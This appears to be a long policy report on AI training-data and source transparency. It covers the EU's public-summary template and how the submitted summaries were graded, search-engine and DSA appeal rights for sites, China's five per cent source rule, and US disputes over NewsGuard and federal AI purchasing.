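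As a provenance check, Carlini and colleagues recommended that dataset builders publish a digital fingerprint of each file, so that later users can tell whether someone has changed it. The fingerprint can't show whether the original was true. Another check, finding out who runs a site, is difficult when the operators imitate a human rights group or hijack the identity of a real journal.

Google can lower a site's ranking or remove it from results. This works even on pages that no list includes, but it can also hurt honest sites. Google therefore notifies owners when it acts against content that outsiders have placed on a site to exploit its reputation, and lets them ask for reconsideration. After talks with the European Commission, Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) announced that, in Europe, the company now ranks such content separately from the rest of the site instead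 of penalising it.

### Whether to publish the rules

Clear rules would help a clinic's owner find out why a page is missing from Google, but spammers could also use them to learn what to fake. As a compromise, Google publishes the factors its reviewers consider for outside content, such as authorship and whether identical copies appear elsewhere, but says that none is necessary or sufficient. It also reserves the right to act against spam that its examples don't cover. Honest applicants therefore have no checklist to rely on, as with the National Library of Medicine's criteria for journals.

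Publishing a rule helps manipulators most when its criteria are easy to fake. Such criteria, including many of those in the journal lists, lose most of their value once they are public. A rule that requires years of sound work, or references that a reviewer will check, remains hard to satisfy even when everyone knows it.

Keeping selection rules secret also protects a retrieval index less than it protects a training corpus. Germain learned within a day that his page had worked, and a marketing firm can try hundreds of variations until it learns what works. The clinic's two doctors have no time for that, so secrecy may hurt them more than it hurts the firm. Someone trying to manipulate a training corpus may wait months for a new model and still struggle to tell whether a planted page had any effect. A developer can also wait to publish its rules until it has finished collecting the corpus,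 as OpenAI did with WebText.

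## What AI developers disclose about their sources, 2020 to 2026

OpenAI was fairly open about the sources of GPT-3's training text. Its 2020 paper includes a table of five sources, with the size of each and its share of training: Common Crawl (60 per cent), WebText2 (22 per cent), two collections of books (8 per cent each) and Wikipedia (3 per cent). The paper does not list the books in the collections, but Gururangan and colleagues could rebuild the quality filter from its description. In September 2026, OpenAI named only one dataset, Common Crawl, in an EU form about the training content of GPT-6 Astra.

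### From a table to a paragraph

OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described the training data only as public data and data licensed from others, and cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding details. Other developers also began disclosing less. They usually issue a model card, a short document on a model's uses, tests and limits, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) notes that some companies had published only "a paragraph or two" about training data.

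The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their models. The average was 40.69, down from 58 the year before, though the two averages aren't directly comparable because the researchers had changed the criteria and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

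Lawmakers have since required some disclosure. A California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post high-level summaries of their datasets, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026). The EU's AI Act goes further by setting a standard form for disclosure and large fines.

### The EU template

Under the AI Act, every company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, dated 24 July 2025, contains the form for this summary. Developers of free, open-source models must complete it too.

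The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 for models already on the market. They may leave gaps for these models if the information is lost or too burdensome to recover, but they must explain why. Open Future warned in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that a company could extend the delay by presenting a new model as an update to an old one.

The form covers the model, the size of its training data, the sources of that data, and the treatment of opt-outs and illegal content. The detail required depends on the source. For licensed datasets, a developer only has to state that it has them and whether they contain text, images, audio or video. It must name other private datasets only if their use is publicly known. For pages its own crawler collected, it must name the crawler, describe its behaviour and list the domains that supplied the most content.

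A large company must list a tenth of the domains from which its crawler collected training material. A small or medium-sized company must list a twentieth of them or 1,000, whichever is fewer. OpenWebText, for example, contains pages from 311,000 domains. A large company that had crawled those sites itself would list 31,100, and a small one would list 1,000. The longer list would probably account for most of the text, since a small fraction of the sites supplied most of the documents. The Essex clinic, with one short page, would not appear on either list.

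The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders, on request, whether they used material from a particular domain. The clinic's doctors could therefore ask about their page, but the developer doesn't have to answer.

Common Crawl creates a larger gap. The domain list covers only what a developer or its contractors crawled, but Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer only has to give its name and a link. If two developers trained on the same page of a newspaper's website, only the one that fetched it directly might have to name the site.

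A developer could also complete the form without revealing its quality thresholds, its mixing weights or anything about its retrieval index. A developer that used only part of a large public dataset must describe its "general approach" to selecting that part. But the Commission does not require the exact mix of sources, and it excludes selection "to increase the capability of the model" from the section on filtering. The Commission also leaves out retrieval because the law refers to training, although it acknowledges that retrieved material may significantly influence a model's answers.

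Some rights holders had wanted much more. A task force of France's copyright advisory council, CSPLA (2024), argued that the law could support a list of the content used. The Commission decided that naming individual works would go beyond a "summary". The European Federation of Journalists criticised the final form and repeated its call for more detail in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025). The Commission's reading fits the wording of the law, but it makes the domain list the only part of the form where most site owners could hope to find their sites.

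### OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra is dated 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on the EU market, so OpenAI met the deadline. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began, but ChatGPT had already been using the model to answer German users since May.

| Field | Required by the template | OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra |
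|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Large public datasets | Name and link for each | Text from Common Crawl, with no link or snapshot dates |
| Licensed datasets | Yes or no, and kinds of media | "Other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description of the content | Data from "a diverse set of domains and contexts" |
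| Crawler | Name, purpose, behaviour and dates | GPTBot, which respects robots.txt; about March 2013 to May 2026 |
| Crawled domains | List of the top 10 per cent | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories, government resources and "region-specific portals" |
| User data | Whether used, and from which products | Yes, including ChatGPT and Codex |
| AI-generated data | Names of models on the market | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, plus unnamed internal and third-party models |
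| Illegal content | General description of measures | Measures that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

The domain entry, which leaves out the domain names, is the clearest departure from the template. The field requires names and gives "example.com" as a model, and the Commission suggests attaching the list as a file. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes it as a list of the top 10 per cent of domains. OpenAI gave no reason for the omission and put "N/A" in the space for comments. It may have relied on the Commission's explanatory notice, which refers to a list of domains "in a summarized narrative form".

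The entry for public datasets may also be incomplete. OpenAI used public datasets of images, audio and video but named none. A dataset counts as large if it supplies more than 3 per cent of all the public data of one type. If none was large, OpenAI must have used at least 34 datasets of each type, because 33 datasets at 3 per cent each would supply only 99 per cent. This is possible, but OpenAI may have left out some large ones.

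The crawling dates are also odd because they include March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded and a decade before it announced GPTBot. The entry presumably includes pages that someone else collected, but OpenAI doesn't say who.

A ChatGPT user could easily misread the section on user data. OpenAI ticked "No" for interactions with "the AI model" and "Yes" for interactions with its other products, giving ChatGPT as an example. The "No" may be literally true, since the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI may still have trained it on people's earlier ChatGPT conversations, depending on their privacy settings.

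### How a Dublin laboratory grades the summaries

Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin and a colleague at Mozilla have developed a way to grade the summaries. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, divide the form into 242 checks. Some concern transparency, such as whether an entry is clear and complete, and others concern usefulness, such as whether a reader can find the document and understand it. An evaluator gives each entry 1 if it is sufficient, 0.5 if it is partly sufficient and 0 if it is not. Each check also has a weight for its importance. With scores vᵢ and weights wᵢ, a group of checks gets

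100 × Σ wᵢvᵢ / Σ wᵢ per cent.

Suppose naming the crawler has a weight of 1 and listing the domains a weight of 3. A developer that names its crawler and gets half marks for the domains because it describes only kinds of site would score 100 × (1 + 1.5)/4, or 62.5 per cent.

The team found only five documents to grade. In January 2026 it found no summaries from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told Euractiv that they were still working out the requirements.

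| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash, a Polish project | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's low marks are a little unfair. It released Phi-4 before August 2025, so no summary is due until 2027, and the researchers weren't sure that Microsoft meant the document as a summary. But the document was unhelpful. Microsoft answered the template's question about public datasets by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

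The team also deducts marks for blank optional fields, so a developer can get a poor grade without having broken the law. A good grade doesn't always mean that the public learns much. Bria AI got an A for usefulness, but it trained its model only on licensed material, about which the template requires very little.

Small differences between grades also deserve little weight. According to the paper, each overall score is the average of the section scores, but the published figures don't match. Bielik's six section scores for usefulness average 83 per cent, for example, but its overall score is 71. The gap between Apertus and Phi-4 is too large for this discrepancy to matter.

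The large developers had begun to publish summaries of their sources by the time enforcement started. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), the AI Accountability Lab reported 39 summaries on 7 August and had graded 38 of them. It judged that another 20 models should have had one. Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C and D for usefulness, and none named the sites the developer had crawled.

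The Lab also found that most developers that used Common Crawl did not specify which snapshots. Naming them would be easy and would partly make up for the missing domain list, because anyone can look up the addresses in a snapshot. Site owners would still not know which pages the developer kept after filtering. Some developers, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers, so owners could not tell which ones to block.

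By early December the number of summaries had risen to 80, of which 64 had been graded, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*. Small open developers were near the top, and two models from the French company Pleias got A+ for both transparency and usefulness. GPT-6 Astra's summary got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the summary for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got C and D+.

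The number of models that the Lab considered to lack a summary also rose, to 46, including 14 from Google. Some of the cases may depend on what counts as a separate model, since Google publishes single documents for whole model families. The Commission allows a shared summary only if the contents would be identical and the developer specifies which models it covers. The Lab thinks Google's family documents omit real differences in training.

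### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand corrections and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that these requests went to developers that had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then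 fine it.

The Commission did not name the companies, and the requests are only a preliminary step before a possible investigation, as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains. The number of published summaries has doubled since early August. The threat of fines probably helped, but developers also released new models in those months, and the Lab may have found older documents it had missed.

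Virkkunen's description suggests that the AI Office first pursued companies that had published nothing. A company with a vague summary could face action later. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the European Commission promises to check summaries against the template and again mentions the top 10 per cent of domains. An official can see that the names are missing from OpenAI's form just by reading it. A developer that submitted a false list would be much harder to catch, because the AI Office does not check whether a model's training included particular works.

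### Are there good reasons for secrecy?

Developers can't easily argue that listing their sources is impractical. The Allen Institute lets anyone download *Olmo 3*'s training text, and Hugging Face's FineWeb includes each page's web address. With records like these, a developer could produce the Commission's domain list by counting. IBM's score on the Transparency Index shows that commercial companies can be open too, although the Lab counts four IBM Granite models among those without an EU summary.

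Fear of lawsuits is a more believable reason for not disclosing sources. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping users' comments, and the Lab found nothing in Anthropic's summary about which domains it had scraped. EleutherAI documented that *The Pile* included Books3, a collection of pirated books, and a complaint from rights holders led to the collection's removal from the web in 2023. A developer that admits using a source may therefore face legal action that a competitor avoids by staying silent.

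That explains why companies keep quiet, but it is a poor reason to let them, since the EU created the disclosure duty partly to help rights holders enforce their rights. It is a better reason to apply the rule to every developer at once. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* suggests that during 2025 companies were waiting for someone else to publish the first complete summary, and enforcement can end that kind of waiting.

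Open Future also suggests that companies may not want to admit that they all rely on much the same public data. If they do, the names of their main sources are not much of a trade secret. The *DataComp-LM* contest showed how much a better filter can improve a model, so a developer's advantage probably lies more in how it filters and mixes the data. The template already protects those methods, along with the terms of licences. Competitors could still use a ranked list of domains to find useful sites they had overlooked, but this harm is small compared with the benefit to thousands of site owners.

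Anyone planning to plant text in training data can already guess that Wikipedia and Reddit are in most corpora, and developers publish the list of domains only after they have collected the data. This weakens another argument a developer could make against naming domains, that it would show manipulators where to plant text. Publishing a quality filter's rules would be riskier, but the EU does not require it.

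## Complaint rights and state control over source lists, 2023 to 2026

People can often use a form to request that their work be removed from a training corpus, but there is seldom one for people who want a page admitted, like the owner of the Essex clinic. European and British regulators have begun to address this gap for search engines. China and the United States have meanwhile used state power to influence which sources AI developers and other companies rely on.

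### Asking to be taken out

Companies can show they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. Those that sign its copyright chapter must name a contact for rights holders and let them complain electronically. They must handle complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, unless a complaint is plainly unfounded or repeats one already answered. Signatories also promise not to crawl sites that European courts or authorities have recognised as persistent, large-scale copyright infringers. The complaint procedure is for rights holders, so it offers little to a site that a developer has wrongly treated as an infringer.

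Some dataset builders accept removal requests too. BigCode, a project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, lets programmers check whether The Stack, its corpus of computer code, includes their work and ask to have it left out of later versions.

OpenAI's page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* provides a form for reporting illegal content, as EU law requires of services that host other people's material. It has no form for sites that want to appear in ChatGPT's answers. A competitor could therefore report a clinic's page as illegal and expect a decision, but the clinic has no equivalent way to ask for inclusion.

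### Google's manual actions

The nearest precedent for a complaint about exclusion comes from ordinary search. When a human reviewer at Google decides that a site has broken the spam rules, the company can apply a manual action, which lowers the site's pages in the results or removes them. It notifies the owner through Search Console, its free tool for website owners. The *Manual Actions report* shows the owner the affected pages, the problem and how to fix it. Fixing only some of the pages doesn't earn a partial return to the results, so the owner must fix them all and then file a reconsideration request that explains the problem and the repairs.

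This is a clear improvement on Beall's list, where publishers often had to guess why they had been included. But it covers few of the ways a page can become hard to find. Google's *Reconsideration requests* defines such a request as one that follows a manual action or a security warning. If Google's automatic systems leave the clinic's page out of the index for poor quality, or rank it on the ninth page of results, the owner gets no notice and has no decision to challenge.

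The procedure also works better for owners who comply than for those who dispute the penalty. Soon after Google began enforcing a new spam policy in 2024, Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google had lifted penalties on some sites that had deleted their coupon pages or hidden them from its index. Google says owners can also use the request to argue that it made a mistake, but these cases don't show how often such arguments succeed.

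### The EU inquiry into penalties on publishers

Google's spam policy against outsiders' content that exploits a site's reputation, such as casino reviews on a university's website, led to a dispute with Europe's news publishers. *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that publishers see sponsored sections and product reviews with sales links as an ordinary source of income for a newspaper, and say a penalty could remove a section from search almost overnight. Google says it is protecting users from deceptive pages, and that casino content should compete with other casino content.

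In November 2025 the European Commission opened an inquiry under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which regulates the largest technology companies and allows fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Google partly gave way, and since 30 August 2026 manual actions under this policy have no longer affected results shown to users in the European Economic Area (EEA), made up of the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. They still apply elsewhere, so a newspaper's coupon page can rank higher in Germany than in the United States.

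Publishers may have won less than this suggests, because Google can still rank the disputed section separately from the rest of the newspaper's site. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* that the section may end up in much the same position in search results as before. Google has not said how long the separation takes or what a site owner would see during it. The Commission welcomed the change as compatible with the DMA and promised to monitor it, according to InternetUA's *Google пішла на поступки ЄС через політику боротьби зі спамом* (2026).

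Eligible sites can now take a dispute over the policy to mediation after a reconsideration request, which may be the more useful gain for a small site. CEDR's *The Google Search Mediation Scheme* describes a free service, run by an independent dispute-resolution body, for EEA businesses that disagree with how Google has applied its conditions of access to their websites. Google set up the scheme because the DMA requires it, and it is the closest thing in EU law to an individual appeal against a search engine.

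A mediator can help two sides agree but can't order Google to restore a page. The Essex clinic can't use the scheme because the United Kingdom is outside the EEA. A clinic in Dublin could, but if its page merely ranked low, it might struggle to show that the dispute concerned Google's conditions of access.

The European Commission has also acted directly on ranking. Its decision of 23 July, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), found that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, hotel and other services more favourably than competing ones. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision*, puts the fine at €460 million, or 0.13 per cent of the turnover of Google's parent company. The decision should help a rival flight-comparison site, but not a page that Google leaves out for other reasons. Its findings don't cover AI Overviews, which are part of a separate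 EU competition investigation, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*.

### ChatGPT becomes a "very large online search engine"

On 31 August 2026 the Commission applied the strictest rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA) to an AI chatbot for the first time. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format", as Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains. The strictest rules apply to search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search feature, more than Microsoft's Bing (119 million) but fewer than Google Search (364 million). By the end of September the ChatGPT feature's six-month average was 185.6 million.

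Reports give different start dates for the new duties. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land (2026) the end of December. The European Commission's announcement, reprinted as *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, allows four months, "i.e. by January 2027". The Act, published by the Council of the EU, also sets four months from the date the Commission notifies the company. The November date is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and the additional duties were not yet in force in early December.

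OpenAI will then have to assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before it launches any feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Under the Act, these risks include negative effects on media freedom and pluralism, elections, and public health. The assessment must consider how the company's algorithms and deliberate manipulation by outsiders contribute to the risks, and account for regional and linguistic differences. OpenAI must then take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks.

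These requirements suit several problems with answer engines, including planted pages and citations mostly to a few large news outlets. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, therefore argue that the assessment should cover how ChatGPT's choice of sources affects publishers' visibility. But the Act doesn't set how many outlets an engine should cite, so OpenAI could acknowledge that ChatGPT rarely cites local newspapers and still argue that its existing measures are enough.

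An outside auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. OpenAI pays for the audit, but the fee can't depend on the result, and the auditor must not have sold the company related services in the previous 12 months. If the opinion is anything less than "positive", the company has a month to say how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to 6 per cent of worldwide revenue.

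Researchers vetted by regulators could learn the most, because they can request internal data to study systemic risks. That data might show why Reddit's citations fell in August. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, is already using this right to investigate whether AI Overviews divert readers from news sites. But access may be slow. PPC Land reports that the German regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and that the applicants withdrew six of them.

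It's also unsettled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Next Web argues that it covers retrieval but not conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that the assessment could extend to training data. This matters because ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. If the designation covers only retrieval, a regulator could ask why a search left out a newspaper but not why the model had learned so little from it.

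Smaller answer engines are exempt from these duties. Anthropic, for example, calculated that its services were well below the threshold in the six months to October 2025.

### Whether a site can appeal

None of these duties lets an individual site challenge its absence from ChatGPT's answers. The DSA gives detailed appeal rights only to users of online platforms, which publish material on their users' behalf. The Commission put Reddit in that category on the same day that it classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so those rights apply to Reddit but not to ChatGPT.

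| Right under the DSA | User whose post Reddit removes for breaking its terms | Site that ChatGPT doesn't cite |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Yes | Not for an ordinary ranking decision |
| Free internal complaint | Yes, for at least six months | No |
| Review by qualified staff, not only software | Yes | No |
| Outside dispute body | Yes, normally with a decision within 90 days, though it isn't binding | No |

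The right to written reasons is the least certain entry. The duty to give them falls on hosting services, and the Act leaves it unclear whether a search engine is one. Even if it is, the company owes reasons only when it restricts material as illegal or contrary to its terms, which it does not do when it ranks a mastitis page below a hospital's page. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* sets out a broader duty, which also applies to search engines, to enforce such restrictions objectively and with regard for media pluralism, but this duty does not cover ordinary ranking either.

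The difference has a practical reason. Reddit removes a specific post at a specific time and can contact the user who wrote it. An answer engine passes over millions of pages for every question, so a duty to explain each omission would be unworkable. This argument is much weaker when a company deliberately blocks a site or sharply reduces how often it cites one, because the company could record and explain that decision.

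A site owner can still complain to a national regulator that OpenAI has broken the Act. For ChatGPT, that regulator is Ireland's media commission, which works with the European Commission. If Germany is a guide, a complaint is unlikely to lead to action, since the German regulator acted on 1.3 per cent of complaints in its first year, according to PPC Land. Enforcement is also slow. The European Commission fined the shopping site Temu in May 2026, two years after designating it. At that pace, any fine for OpenAI would come in about August 2028.

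### The United Kingdom's rules for Google

The Essex clinic has to turn to the UK regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). In October 2025 the CMA gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows the regulator to set rules for the company's conduct. The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed two rules that bear on source selection. The first would require Google to show that it ranks businesses fairly, including in its AI features, and to offer an effective way to raise and investigate problems. This could help a clinic that never received a manual action, the main case that Google's existing procedure misses. The second would let publishers keep their pages out of AI Overviews and the training of Google's other AI models without leaving ordinary search.

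Publishers argue that they can't bargain with Google as long as refusing its AI summaries also costs them search traffic. Google replied that it was exploring a way for sites to opt out of the summaries alone, but that new controls must not break search or make it fragmented and confusing. Both concerns are reasonable. The opt-out would help a large newspaper that can sell its articles elsewhere more than it would help a clinic that wants more people to see its advice.

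### China's five per cent rule

China's government regulates sources before training begins. In February 2024 its national committee for cybersecurity standards issued basic security requirements for generative AI services. A developer must check each source before and after collecting from it, and must not use the source if either check finds that more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or unhealthy". A recommended national standard on the same subject took effect on 1 November 2025.

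The requirements are not law, but officials use them as a guide in the security assessment of chatbots that could influence public opinion. A company must pass this assessment before offering such a chatbot to the public. The forbidden categories include pornography, ethnic hatred and discrimination, incitement to subvert state power, and harm to the country's image. Developers must also exclude from training data any information that the authorities have blocked under cybersecurity law, so the state's web filter limits what models can be trained on.

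The rule penalises a whole source for a small part of it. If 60 of a site's 1,000 pages fall into a forbidden category, the developer must discard the other 940 as well. A small sample can also exclude a site that is under the limit. Suppose that 4 per cent of a large site's pages are forbidden and a developer checks 100 at random. The chance of finding more than five forbidden pages, and so rejecting the site, is

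1 − Σ C(100, k) × 0.04ᵏ × 0.96¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5,

or about 21 per cent. A cautious developer has little reason to take a larger sample, because officials may punish it for admitting a bad source but not for rejecting a good one.

The Chinese government argues that companies should answer for what their models produce, and that excluding harmful text is safer than suppressing it afterwards. A numerical limit is also more specific than a general duty to use lawful data. An earlier draft required each developer to keep a blacklist of sources, but the final version dropped that requirement. Critics object mainly to the categories of harmful text, because a state that forbids harm to its image can use a safety rule to remove criticism of itself. The limit is public, but the requirements don't give a hearing to sites that developers reject.

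### NewsGuard and the Federal Trade Commission

In the United States, the government has come into conflict with NewsGuard, a company that makes source lists. NewsGuard sells its ratings of news sites to advertisers and AI companies. It scores each site out of 100 on nine published criteria, such as whether the site corrects errors, and says it contacts a site for comment before criticising it. Conservative outlets, notably the broadcaster Newsmax, say the ratings are biased against them.

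In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, demanded documents from NewsGuard as part of an inquiry into advertising boycotts. Later that year the FTC allowed the advertising group Omnicom to buy a rival on condition that Omnicom did not steer clients' advertising away from outlets because of their politics. The final terms also restrict Omnicom's use of lists based on journalistic standards set by a third party, although individual clients can still choose where they advertise. NewsGuard says the FTC changed the wording after Newsmax asked it to, and that the change was aimed at NewsGuard.

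NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that its ratings are speech protected by the First Amendment and that the government is punishing it for them. The FTC argues that a few advertising groups control a large share of spending, so a shared exclusion list can let them act together and deprive an outlet of income. If competing advertising agencies had agreed to avoid certain outlets, they could have broken competition law, even if they had good reasons.

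Stopping one advertising agency from using one company's ratings is harder to justify. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously reaffirmed that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech the officials dislike. The condition on Omnicom resembles that kind of indirect pressure, though Omnicom accepted it to complete a merger. Newsmax's complaint about bias also deserves an answer, but NewsGuard publishes its criteria and invites outlets to reply, so they are better able to contest their ratings than the publishers on Beall's list were.

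The dispute could affect AI even if no court mentions AI. A developer that licenses NewsGuard's ratings to keep propaganda out of answers might drop them because of the political risk, and outsiders would probably never find out.

### Neutrality in government purchases

The US government also influences AI developers as a customer. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directing agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first is "truth-seeking", which means a model should prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is "ideological neutrality", which means developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency cancels a contract because the model breaks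 these terms, the supplier may have to pay for its removal.

The order's supporters argue that a government may specify what it buys and that taxpayers should not pay for a model that distorts facts. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and other historical figures in its images. Critics reply that the order is not neutral, because it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma, and that vague terms backed by a financial penalty will lead companies to guess what officials want. A developer is also unlikely to maintain an entirely separate model for the government, so changes made to win a contract could affect all its users.

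The order contains no source list, and suppliers can show compliance by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions or test results, without handing over its parameters. How the order applies to sources is therefore uncertain. Yang's audit, for example, found that AI search systems rarely cited right-leaning outlets. If that imbalance came from a quality filter not designed to be political, it would not obviously count as an intentional judgement. A supplier that deliberately cited more right-leaning outlets to please an agency might come closer to breaking the rule.
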